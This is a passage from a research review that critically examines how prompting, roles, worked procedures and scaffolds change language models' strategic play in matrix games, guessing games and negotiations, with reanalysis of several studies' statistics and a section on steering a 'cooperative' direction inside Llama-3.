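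Without step-by-step prompting, o3-mini had the highest τ in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and o1 in four, counting ties. All three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Jia and colleagues then asked 13 of the other models to reason step by step. Among the 166 model-game pairs with τ estimates for both prompts, τ rose in 81 and fell in 85.

Some of the changes were large. In the standard zero-sum game, Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.131 to 4.264, while GPT-4o fell from 1.543 to 0.511. Claude 3 Opus also fell from 4.225 to 0.564 in a game where the player doesn't know which of two payoff tables applies. The first row of that game gives the player a higher payoff in both tables, whatever the other player does, and leads to the best joint result. No reasonable preference explains choosing the other row, so step-by-step reasoning may have made the model's choices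 worse, unless the test harness misread the longer answers.

Jia and colleagues conclude that asking models to reason step by step helps those that reason poorly and can distract those that reason well. Chance could produce the same pattern, because an unusually low first estimate will tend to be followed by a higher one even if nothing has changed, and an unusually high one by a lower one. The baseline prompt also told models "do not include any thinking process", and the step-by-step prompt repeated the goal of maximising the payoff. A gain could therefore come from lifting the ban on visible reasoning or from repeating the goal.

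Riemer and colleagues' results are mixed too. Step-by-step reasoning halved Llama-3 70B's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors but nearly doubled it in the Battle of the Sexes. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's Prisoner's Dilemma, the request pushed models strongly toward defection. Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting, and the two larger Qwen models mostly defected on average, though Qwen2.5-32B varied widely between runs.

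### A role

A role such as "you are a rational agent" can give the model a preference, because economists often use "rational" for a player who maximises their own payoff. It can also introduce words like "rational" and "payoff", which are common in game theory textbooks that also contain the standard answers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave the rational-agent role to every model in every condition, so their results don't show what the role added.

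Phelps and Russell tested GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, in altruistic, competitive and selfish roles. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* reports that they found GPT-3.5 could turn these descriptions into suitable behaviour to some extent, but with limitations.

Wyatt (2026), in *Participation or Observation*, tested a much larger set of instructions. He combined short phrases into 282 system prompts, added a condition with no system prompt, and collected 31,638 responses to a Prisoner's Dilemma about two arrested accomplices. The model had to choose between confessing and staying silent and explain its choice. The prompt gave the prison terms but no goal. These are the confession rates for some of the phrases:

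| Phrase in the system prompt | Confessed |
|---|---|
| "Consider your values" | 0% |
| "This is real life" | 13% |
| "Think step by step" | 14% |
| "You are human" | 18% |
| No system prompt | 35% |
| "This is not hypothetical" | 51% |
| "You must decide" | 77% |
| "Make your choice now" | 83% |

Wyatt's explanation is that some phrases lead the model to reason as a participant and others lead it to recall a textbook answer. To measure this, he counted words such as "we", "trust" and "fair" as signs of participation, and "optimal" and "dominant strategy" as signs of observation. The resulting score correlated with confession at -0.54. But the participant words also included "cooperate" and "mutual", which a model is likely to use when explaining why it stayed silent, so part of the correlation is built into the measure. A simpler explanation for the first row is that the model had no goal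 until "Consider your values" suggested a moral one.

The rates are also averages over prompts that mostly contained several phrases, so they don't isolate the effect of any one phrase. All the responses came from Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, playing one game. The paper lists no journal or conference, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

"Think step by step" was associated with less defection in Wyatt's data but more in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's, although both tested Qwen2.5 models. This may be because step-by-step reasoning strengthens whatever considerations the prompt already contains. Wyatt's prompt mentioned an accomplice and gave no goal, while Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's described the models as rational agents maximising their own payoff.

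Jia and colleagues tested demographic roles by opening the prompt with a person's age, sex, education, religion, politics and other characteristics, and telling the model to consider how such a person makes decisions. This changes the task from finding the best move to guessing what someone else would do, so a lower τ need not mean worse reasoning. They report that GPT-4o reasoned more deeply in female roles, with τ 0.27 higher than in male roles, and that Gemma-2 did so in heterosexual roles.

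The evidence for these effects is weak. None of Gemma-2's differences between sexual orientations reaches the 5% significance threshold. Across all 22 models, Jia and colleagues estimated 484 effects, and about 30 pass that threshold. Chance would produce about 24, and they don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. They also report that step-by-step prompting made more characteristics matter, but about 14 of the 286 effects pass in that condition, which is what chance would produce.

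### Predicting before choosing

A model that can predict its opponent's move may still not use the prediction when choosing its own. In their 2023 preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (published as an article in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues proposed asking the model for its prediction first, so that the prediction is already in its context when it chooses.

The researchers tested this on the Battle of the Sexes. If both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. Otherwise, both earned nothing. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and earned an average of 5 points per round. Even a selfish player should have matched the partner every time, which would have earned an average of 8.5. Yet when asked to predict the partner's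 next move, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5. When asked to make that prediction before choosing, it also began to alternate from round 5.

In the 2025 article, 195 people played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4, prompted with or without the request to predict. In the Battle of the Sexes, the request helped the two sides coordinate and raised the human players' scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the human players' scores did not change measurably, but the two sides cooperated slightly more often. A prediction can't change the best action in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, so the request probably did more than supply a belief about the other player's move. Akata and colleagues also describe it as asking the model to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes, which may highlight the benefits of cooperation.

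Riemer and colleagues found the method much less effective on open models. It reduced Llama-3 70B's regret in two games but increased it in the Battle of the Sexes (first table). With one version of the prompt, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from late 2023, predicted its partner's move in Rock, Paper, Scissors correctly 92% of the time but did not reliably play the best response. Its regret was 0.643, whereas best responses to its predictions would have left a regret of 0.119.

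Giving Llama-3 70B the partner's actual move did not solve the problem either. A player who knows that the partner will play Rock can reach zero regret by playing Paper, but the model's regret was still 0.238. Even with a correct belief, it failed either to find the best response or to play it.

A newer reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters and trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, showed the opposite pattern in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Its regret was 0.074, slightly better than the simple learning program's, although only 64% of its stated predictions were correct. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither good predictions nor good play guarantees the other. The same model did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that responds to the model's previous moves, with a regret of 4.789 compared with the program's 0.248.

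### A cooperative override inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked inside the models for the cause of their cooperation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the residual stream. A method called the logit lens uses these numbers to calculate which answer the model would give if it stopped after a given layer.

The lens favoured "Defect" in the first 24 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end, but the final layer cut it to 39%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override. It also appeared in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, where the final probability of "Cooperate" was higher, at 82% and 59%.

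The researchers describe the override as a direction, a pattern spread across the numbers in the residual stream. They did not find a "circuit" in the sense of a small set of parts. When they switched off the five attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) that focused most on the opponent's past moves, the probability of cooperating changed by only 0.04.

To test whether this direction affects the choice, they changed it in two ways:

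- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at three layers. Pushing one way raised the probability of defecting from 61% to more than 99%, and pushing the other way raised cooperation to 97%.
- **Clamping** sets the strength of the direction to a fixed value at a single layer, for the last position in the text only. As the value rose from -30 to +30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 93%, and the model still wrote fluent text.

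Random directions had only erratic effects, which is good evidence that this direction influences the choice. But when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the search on new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction, and clamping that one did very little. They also intervened only in Llama-3-8B, which defected in nearly every round of the named game, so they have not shown that the override causes the larger models to cooperate.

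The main link they draw between the override and behaviour across models is also wrong. They claim that the final lens readings rank the three models in the same order as their behaviour with step-by-step reasoning does, and describe Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative in that condition. But its distance from equilibrium there was 0.00, which means it almost always defected.

### Prompts that give away the answer

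Lekeas and Stamatopoulos disclose another problem. Their description of the Prisoner's Dilemma contained the line "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal" ("Pareto optimal" means that neither player could do better without the other doing worse). A model that defected might have been following this line without working anything out. To check, they removed the line and then changed other parts of the prompt. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when answering in one word:

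| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game's name also removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Removing the equilibrium hint made almost no difference, so it does not explain these results. The action names mattered far more. The three larger models almost always cooperated as long as the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". The late rise in the lens readings also disappeared with neutral names. Cooperation may have suited a repeated game, but it can't have come only from reasoning about the payoffs, because renaming the actions doesn't change them.

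### Able to find a strategy, or willing to play it

An instruction can enable a model to find a strategy by giving it room to compute or a step it had left out. It can also get the model to play a strategy it could already find. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that their models could already find the equilibrium strategy, but a circuit triggered by words suppressed it. Steering fits this view, because it changed Llama-3-8B's choice without adding any information about the game.

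Their follow-up test weakens the argument. They generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral action names, which removed the words that trigger the override. If the models had been competent all along, they should have played close to equilibrium in these games. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 42% of them, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. The test did not compare direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, so better prompting might raise the figures. The results suggest that the models' cooperation in the named game depended on its wording and that most of them were also poor at finding equilibria.

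Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who always plays Rock is a better test of ability than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because unwillingness can't explain a loss.

When a prompt states the equilibrium, a tester learns more if the model departs from it than if the model follows it. If a model cooperates after reading that both players defect in equilibrium, missing information can't be the reason. The section "When stated beliefs, explanations and moves do not match" covers this gap between what a model has been told and what it does. If the model defects, the tester can't tell whether it could have found the equilibrium alone. One way to find out is to keep the hint and change the payoffs so that the hint is false. A model that works from the payoffs will then ignore the hint.

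## Writing a reasoning procedure into the prompt

Algorithmic framing gives the model the steps of a reasoning procedure, either as instructions or as solved examples to imitate, instead of only asking it to think step by step. On some games, it raised older models' accuracy from chance to near-perfect. On newer models trained to reason, the few measured effects are small or negative.

### Worked examples from a prompt compiler

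Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, wrote a program they call a prompt compiler. It takes a small game and writes out a full solution in plain English, which goes into the prompt as a demonstration. The solutions combine search (going through the possible combinations of actions), value assignment (working out what each is worth to a player) and belief tracking (inferring something the player cannot see). In one demonstration, the model takes the part of Gopher, who plays against Bob:

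| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gopher plays a1** | 8, 7 | 6, 5 |
| **Gopher plays a2** | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |

The demonstration goes through these steps:

1. Search Bob's actions. With b1 he gets 7 or 3, depending on Gopher. With b2 he gets 5 or 1.
2. Assign values. On average, b1 is worth (7 + 3)/2 = 5 to Bob and b2 is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Bob wants to maximise his reward, so he will play b1.
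3. Search Gopher's actions, given b1. Gopher gets 8 from a1 and 4 from a2.
4. Compare them. 8 is more than 4, so Gopher plays a1.

This game has no hidden information, so it doesn't require tracking beliefs. In another game, Bob knows which of two states the world is in, while Gopher sees only Bob's action. The demonstration shows how to infer the state by calculating what that action would earn Bob in each state and choosing the one where it earns him more. With these steps, the model chose correctly in 14 of 15 games with hidden states, compared with 7 of 15 without them.

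In step 2, Bob averages his payoffs as if Gopher chose at random. Gandhi and colleagues call such an opponent naive. Bob is at level 1 on the level-k ladder described earlier, so a model that follows the procedure plays at level 2. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a naive partner hunts hare, so the model should hunt hare too. The procedure doesn't involve finding equilibria and never produces a mixed strategy.

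The main tests used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced. The prompt contained two easy demonstrations, one like the game above and one with tied payoffs. The 2x2 tests used five payoff versions of each of seven games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The two-stage games combined a simultaneous move with a sequential one. The table shows how often the model picked the best response.

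| Prompt | Simultaneous 2x2 (35 games) | Sequential 2x2 (35 games) | Two-stage (30 games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Think step by step | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Two examples, answers only | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Two full demonstrations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Demonstrations without search | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Demonstrations without values | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

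The prompts with answers only are the most useful comparison, because they also contain solved games. Accuracy on the simultaneous games was 0.37 with the answers alone and 1.00 with the reasoning written out, so the written steps accounted for the improvement. Removing search or values from the prompt lowered accuracy in every type of game. However, the model still solved 31 of the 35 simultaneous games without values, and with so few games, a difference of four could be chance. Even 35 out of 35 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 90%.

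The low baselines are harder to explain. Guessing would solve about half of the 2x2 games, so step-by-step prompting did no better than guessing in the simultaneous ones, and the prompt without examples did worse. The smaller model text-curie-001 solved 27 of the 35 games with the answers-only examples and 27 with the full demonstrations. A model that always named the same action could get scores like these if that action were right in most of the games.

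The demonstrations also supply information about the opponent. Gandhi and colleagues write that an instruction describes the opponent, Bob, as naive, but the worked solution shows that this means he averages over Gopher's actions. Without the demonstrations, a model could have assumed Bob was more sophisticated and made a sensible choice that the test marked as wrong.

### What a perfect score shows

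In the 2x2 tests, Bob reasons the same way as in the demonstrations and the payoffs have the same structure, so the model can follow the template and fill in new numbers. The prompt also supplies the method for forming a belief and finding a best response. A perfect score therefore shows that the model can carry out the method, but not that it would think of the method unaided or notice when the method doesn't apply.

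Gandhi and colleagues also tested games that differed more from the template. After seeing demonstrations of only 2x2 games, code-davinci-002 solved 28 of 30 games in which a player had three or four actions and all 15 games with three players. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, solved 28 of the 35 simultaneous 2x2 games but only 4 of the 15 games with three players, which suggests that it depended more on the template. For the largest games, Gandhi and colleagues split the search across separate model calls and added a calculator, as covered under "Scaffolds that do part of the strategic work outside the model".

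The strongest evidence of flexibility comes from changing the goal. The demonstrations show only players who maximise their own reward. When told to help Bob maximise his reward, code-davinci-002 chose correctly in all 35 games, compared with one of 35 without examples. It also scored 33 of 35 on "daxity", an invented goal defined as the player's own payoff minus the opponent's. The model must have adapted the value step to each new goal, because copying the demonstrations would have led it to maximise its own reward. Solved examples don't always help, though. They lowered accuracy on unnamed matrices in a test described under "Recognising a familiar game instead of working out the answer".

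### Prompts that recurse on the opponent's reasoning

A procedure can also be recursive, with the model predicting an opponent who is predicting the model. The standard illustration is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picks at random, the average is about 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8.

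In general, level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. The guesses shrink towards 0, and everyone guessing 0 is the Nash equilibrium. We can also turn the formula around to estimate depth from a guess:

depth = ln(guess/50) / ln(2/3)

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) collects average guesses from earlier experiments on people. Laboratory participants averaged 35.13, a reasoning depth of 0.87, and readers of financial newspapers averaged 23.08, a depth of 1.91. The winning number among those readers was two-thirds of 23.08, or 15.4. A level-3 guess would have come close, while an equilibrium guess would have lost badly.

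Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 play a version of the game in which the target is 0.8 of the average, so successive levels of reasoning lead to guesses of 50, 40, 32 and 25.6. A program carries out this recursion through separate calls to the model. At K = 1, the model chooses from the situation and its own past play without predicting anyone's choice. At K = 2, the program first asks the model, in a fresh session for each opponent, what that opponent would choose at K = 1, then gives it the predictions and asks for its own choice. At K = 3, the program predicts each opponent's choice with the K = 2 procedure. With four opponents, the published algorithm makes 5 calls per decision at K = 2 and 21 at K = 3.

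Zhang and colleagues report that the method raised GPT-4's depth in the first round from 0.25 to 1.89, close to that of the newspaper readers. But most of this depth is built into the program. A direct answer at depth 0.25 is a guess of about 47. If the model expects others to guess 47 and takes 0.8 of that, it reaches a depth of 1.25, and repeating the step brings it to 2.25. The measured depths were 1.18 at K = 2 and 1.89 at K = 3, slightly below what following the procedure exactly would produce. GPT-4 could therefore carry out each step, but the program determined the number of steps.

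Greater depth in the first round also doesn't explain why the method won more often. Plain step-by-step prompting reached a depth of 1.25, slightly more than the K = 2 method did. Against seven kinds of opponent, K = 2 won 65% of rounds, step-by-step prompting won 42% (the paper gives 32%, but its seven results average 42%), and asking for a prediction before the choice won 40%. The difference may come from learning over the ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that predictions from the separate sessions, each of which included the opponent's past choices, improved quickly and were more accurate than predictions made in a single prompt.

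The best depth of reasoning depended on the opponents. Against opponents who answered directly, players using K = 2 won 82% of rounds and players using K = 3 won 77%. Against opponents using K = 2, players using K = 3 won 60%, compared with 52% for K = 2. These differences are small for ten games of ten rounds, but the pattern makes sense. A player does best by reasoning one level deeper than the others, and a player who goes further overestimates how deeply they reason.

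### Games in which every level acts differently

A guess shows how deeply a player reasons because each level of reasoning leads to a different number. Games with only two actions, like the earlier matrix games, can't separate the levels this way. Gandhi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested opponents who anticipate the model's reasoning. Their original prompt, which ignores that anticipation, still gave the right answer in roughly four-fifths of the games because the deeper reasoning led back to the same action.

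Even with more actions available, players at different levels may choose the same one. In a one-shot version of a negotiation game that Zhang and colleagues used, two players each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims six of ten identical items, a level-1 player claims the other four. A level-2 player expects a claim of four and so claims six, as the level-0 player did.

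Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, use this example to argue that a test of depth needs games in which no two of the tested levels choose the same action. They published four such games in August 2026:

- **Modified 11–20 game.** Two players each pick a number from 50 to 70 and earn that number. A player earns 24 more for being exactly 2 below the opponent, or 8 more for being exactly 1 below. Level 0 picks 70, and each further level goes down by 2, reaching 50 at level 10.
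- **All-pay auction.** Two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and both pay their bids. Level 0 bids 0, and each level bids 1 more than the last.
- **Nash demand game.** Two players demand shares of 20. If the demands fit, both players get them. If not, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the other earns nothing. The levels go 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11, then jump to 9.
- **Ring 11–20.** Five players sit in a ring and pick numbers from 1 to 20. Each earns their number, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. The levels go 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, then return to 20.

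The irregular steps follow from the payoffs. Suppose a player in the ring expects both neighbours to pick 11. Picking 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18, picking 20 earns 20, and picking 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21, so the sequence jumps up from 11 to 18. In the other three games, a model could work out one step and repeat it without simulating any further reasoning, but in the ring this shortcut fails from level 4.

### A stated level or a record of past play

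Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies ran from level 1 to level 10. In the recursive condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. In the inductive condition, the model got no description but could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. A program generated these choices by logit quantal response, so they contained some noise. The table gives the percentage of replies at exactly the correct level, first with the description and then with the least noisy histories.

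| Game | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek v4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 91.0 / 90.5 | 88.5 / 90.0 | 89.5 / 80.5 |
| All-pay auction | 54.0 / 14.0 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 91.0 / 18.0 |
| Nash demand | 49.0 / 2.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 86.5 / 0.5 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1 / 61.1 | 86.0 / 64.4 | 71.1 / 65.6 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When given a description of the opponent, three of the four models usually reached the right level, even in the ring, where repeating a constant step doesn't work. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2024 study by Kader and Lee that estimated a depth of about three for reasoning models in guessing games and below two for people. The depths here are much greater, but the prompt told the model how many times to repeat the reasoning. They are therefore evidence of how deeply a model can reason, not of how deeply it would reason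 if nobody specified a level.

Sonnet 4.6's low scores are mostly due to miscounting. It was within one level of the target in 91 to 100% of trials in each game, and its individual best responses were correct, but it stopped one step early. These errors began when the target went above level 4, which is also where the prompts changed. The prompts described opponents at levels 0 to 3 with phrases such as "a basic strategic thinker", but gave a level number and a definition of the ladder for higher-level opponents. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wording from that of depth. Sonnet may have interpreted the numbering differently.

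Models scored much worse in the inductive trials, where they reasoned from past play, than when they were given a description, partly because of how their choices were scored. The scoring treats the reply to the opponent's most common choice as correct, even when the noise in the opponent's choices makes another reply better. For example, by Zhang and Sarkar's formula, a level-3 opponent in the auction bids 3 about 63% of the time, 4 about 23% and higher almost all of the rest. The scoring counts a bid of 4 as correct, but 4 earns 5.0 on average against this opponent, while 5 earns 5.9. A model that bid 5 would be scored as one level away from the target, and the models were within one level in 77.5 to 89.5% of auction trials.

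The same problem is larger in the Nash demand game, where accuracy was lowest. A level-3 opponent most often demands 17, but only 44% of the time, and otherwise usually demands less. The target reply of 16 earns 5.7 on average, while 13 earns about 9.4. In the modified 11–20 game, models facing a level-9 opponent picked 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar count these as failures because the target was 50, but 50 earns about 68 on average against that opponent, and 70 earns 70 for certain. The models may still have reasoned badly in many of these trials, but we can't determine how often from the accuracy figures.

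The inductive condition also doesn't require recursion. A model that sees an opponent pick 60 repeatedly can choose 58 without asking why the opponent picks 60. Accuracy was higher in trials where the model's reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice (for example, 21% vs. 10% for DeepSeek v4 Pro). Zhang and Sarkar found this by sorting existing trials, so it doesn't show that prompting a model to reason this way would help. Such reasoning may be more common in games where the target is easier to reach.

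### Do written procedures help models trained to reason?

For a reasoning model, a written procedure may repeat what the model would do anyway or hinder it. Singh (2026) tested this in *Scaffolding the Strategist* with GPT-4.1-mini, a standard model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, using eight questions about Hotelling's model of competition. In Hotelling's model, two sellers choose where to locate and what to charge, and each customer buys wherever the price plus the cost of travel is lowest. In five of the questions, the model must work out the consequences of given facts, such as a rise in one seller's costs. In the other three, it must infer something from data, such as a rival's strategy from its past prices.

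Singh wrote each of the eight questions in three wordings and ran each wording three times under five conditions, for 720 answers in total. GPT-5.2 scored them from 0 to 10. Without any added procedure, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 6.25 and GPT-5-mini 6.55. The table shows how each procedure changed those averages.

| Added procedure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| State binding principles, then answer | +0.21 | -0.63 |
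| Check answers for contradictions and revise | -0.27 | -0.76 |
| Separate principles, predictions and conclusion | -0.40 | +0.31 |
| Challenge the answer, then keep or revise it | -0.57 | -1.47 |

Singh argues that a procedure should provide what a model lacks without duplicating what it already does. On this view, binding principles give the standard model an anchor but interfere with the reasoning model's own deliberation, while separate phases help the reasoning model organise it. The results fit this explanation, but the two models differ in more than their training to reason, so comparing one model of each kind can't show which difference matters.

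The gains are also weak evidence that any of the procedures helped. For the first and third procedures, Singh's statistical tests show that the two models' scores changed by different amounts, but not that either model improved. GPT-5-mini's gain of 0.31 has a p-value of about 0.11 based on the eight question scores, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The baseline also included some procedure, because the answer forms already had fields for items such as a step-by-step derivation. The harm from challenging an answer is much clearer for GPT-5-mini, whose score fell by almost 1.5 points.

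Singh also claims that separating the phases closed GPT-5-mini's gap between identifying the right principle and applying it. Without the procedure, the model identified the right principle in 10 of 27 answers to the three inference questions and applied it correctly in 5. With the procedure, both numbers were 7, so part of the gap closed because the model identified the right principle less often. The paper still reports a gap in 4 of the 27 answers, because the 7 answers that identified the right principle were not the same 7 that applied it correctly.

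A more basic problem is that several questions start from a supposed equilibrium that isn't one. In it, sellers at opposite corners of a square each charge $25, sell to half of 1,000 customers and earn $12,500. But with the travel costs stated in the prompt, a seller who cuts the price to $24 attracts 875 customers and earns $21,000. A procedure that makes a model derive its answer from principles could lead it to reject the premise, and the scoring might then penalise correct reasoning. We can't tell how often this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to treat differences of a few tenths of a point as differences in strategic ability.

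Other evidence on reasoning models is limited. Zhang and Sarkar enabled reasoning where the models supported it, and their results show that these models can follow a recursive description to considerable depth. But they never explained the opponent's level without also describing the recursion, so they didn't measure what the written procedure added. Jia and colleagues left the top-scoring reasoning models out of their step-by-step test.

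*Engineering Simplicity* compares prompts that give models different reasoning procedures in economic mechanisms, including two-sided matching, where participants rank each other and a rule pairs them up. Prompts that guided models through contingent reasoning (working out the best action for each thing the others might do) substantially improved play, as did descriptions that made the incentives clear. Prompts to plan ahead or reason about others' beliefs consistently made play worse. This would make sense in a mechanism with a dominant strategy, where checking each case leads to the best action and predicting what others will do can only lead the model away from it.

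## Scaffolds that do part of the strategic work outside the model

A written procedure leaves every step to the model, but a scaffold can take over some of them. It can keep a record of past play, set the order of the calculations, test moves in simulated games, or compute the whole strategy and leave the model only to put it into words. The more a scaffold does, the less a good result shows about the model. The studies in this section used models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have replaced, so the effect sizes are historical.

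### Memory and advice

The simplest scaffolds only add text to the prompt. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, play each other in 15 small matrix games of 30 rounds each. The baseline prompt gave the payoffs and the round number but no record of earlier rounds. The memory prompt added both players' past moves and payoffs. In the chat condition, the model had two exchanges, in messages of up to 50 words, with an advisor played by a model of the same type.

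Points depend on the opponent as well as the player, so Liu and colleagues estimated each model's average level of reasoning from its choices. One of their two statistical models spreads players over levels with the same formula that Jia and colleagues used. These are its estimates, averaged over the six models:

| Condition | Average level |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.83 |
| Advisor | 0.52 |
| Memory of the last 10 rounds | 1.14 |
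| Memory of all rounds | 1.20 |
| Memory of all rounds and advisor | 0.77 |

Full memory raised the estimate for all six models. The advisor lowered it for five and raised it for DeepSeek-V3, from 0.71 to 1.05.

Liu and colleagues conclude that memory improves strategic reasoning and chat worsens it, but both effects have simpler explanations. A record of past play shows what the opponent tends to do, and a model can react to that without considering how the opponent thinks, as in Zhang and Sarkar's tests with past choices.

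Liu and colleagues suggest that the advisor's effect came from models accepting cooperative suggestions. As in Jia and colleagues' estimates, cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma lowers a model's estimated level, whatever its reason for cooperating. The chat prompts also said that the advisor wanted to help "achieve the best possible outcome", while the baseline prompt stated no goal. Advice may therefore have changed the models' goals without changing their ability to reason.

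### Fixed workflows

A workflow takes the model through a decision in a set order. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents one for games with simultaneous moves. The model works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then its own best reply to each of the opponent's actions, and summarises the results as a strategy. For games in which players take turns, the paper uses backward induction, which starts at the last move and works back.

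In their Escalation Game, Alice can stay out, which gives both players 0, or escalate. If she escalates, Bob can give way, which earns Alice 1 and costs Bob 2, or escalate too. Alice then either backs down (-2 for her, 1 for Bob) or fights on (-1 each). Backward induction solves the game in three steps:

1. At the last move, Alice prefers -1 to -2, so she fights on.
2. Bob can foresee this. Escalating will earn him -1 and giving way -2, so he escalates.
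3. Alice can foresee both moves. Escalating will earn her -1 and staying out 0, so she stays out.

Hua and colleagues tested four models on ten games, with ten runs per game. Averaged over the games, the workflow raised the share of runs that ended in a Nash equilibrium from 33% to 75% for GPT-4o, from 48% to 76% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 59% to 71% for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's o1, the only reasoning model, had less room to improve and went from 78% to 81%.

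The model still has to carry out each step and can fail. With the workflow, Claude 3 Opus reached the equilibrium of the Escalation Game in only 3 of 10 runs. In one explanation, it preferred a chance of earning 1 to a certain 0 and never worked out that Bob would escalate.

The workflow also can't settle which of two equilibria to play. In the Battle of the Sexes, a list of best replies shows only that each player should match the other, and the success rate stayed between 30% and 50%. In a game about two drivers at a junction, where one should wait and the other go, Claude 3 Opus fell from 7 successes in 10 runs to 1. In a competition between two firms with six actions each, o1 fell from 7 successes to 3. Ten runs is a small sample, but o1's result is consistent with Singh's finding that a procedure can hinder a reasoning model.

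A workflow can also make a model's strategy more resistant to persuasion. When the players talked for four rounds before a Prisoner's Dilemma, the three models other than o1 ended in mutual defection in at most 1 of 10 runs. With the workflow's conclusion in the prompt, they did so in at least 9 of 10. Hua and colleagues count this as an improvement, although both players would have earned more by cooperating.

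### Does a workflow leave an agent open to exploitation?

Hua and colleagues wrote another workflow for *Deal or No Deal*, a game in which Alice and Bob divide some books, hats and balls by talking. Each player privately values the whole pool at 10 points, but they value the individual items differently. The workflow goes like this:

1. Treat every possible set of values for the other player as equally likely.
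2. Find the splits that might be envy-free, meaning that neither player would prefer the other's share, and propose the one that is best for oneself.
3. If the other player refuses, lower the probability of the values under which they would have accepted.
4. Repeat until there is a deal.

The program sets the rule, but the model has to work out which splits satisfy it. Hua and colleagues ran the game on 44 hard cases, in which the two players wanted similar items. On average, the best possible split would have earned the two players 12.48 points combined. The table shows the results for pairs in which both players ran the same model.

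| Model | Deals, no workflow | Joint points, no workflow | Deals, both use workflow | Joint points, both use workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 11.11 | 100% | 12.11 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7.14 | 100% | 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 5.70 | 100% | 12.31 |

When only one player used the workflow, that player always earned less than the other. Hua and colleagues call this exploitation. They explain that the workflow makes an agent look for fair splits, while its opponent is free to ask for more.

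A player can earn less than the opponent and still gain from using the workflow. To find out, we have to compare the same player's points with and without the workflow. The next table does this for players whose opponent didn't use a workflow.

| Player | Own points, no workflow | Own points, workflow | Opponent's points against the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet as Alice | 5.55 | 4.88 | 6.57 |
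| Sonnet as Bob | 5.57 | 5.70 | 6.39 |
| GPT-4o as Alice | 2.80 | 3.66 | 6.18 |
| GPT-4o as Bob | 4.38 | 4.14 | 5.75 |
| Opus as Alice | 2.68 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| Opus as Bob | 3.02 | 4.57 | 4.86 |

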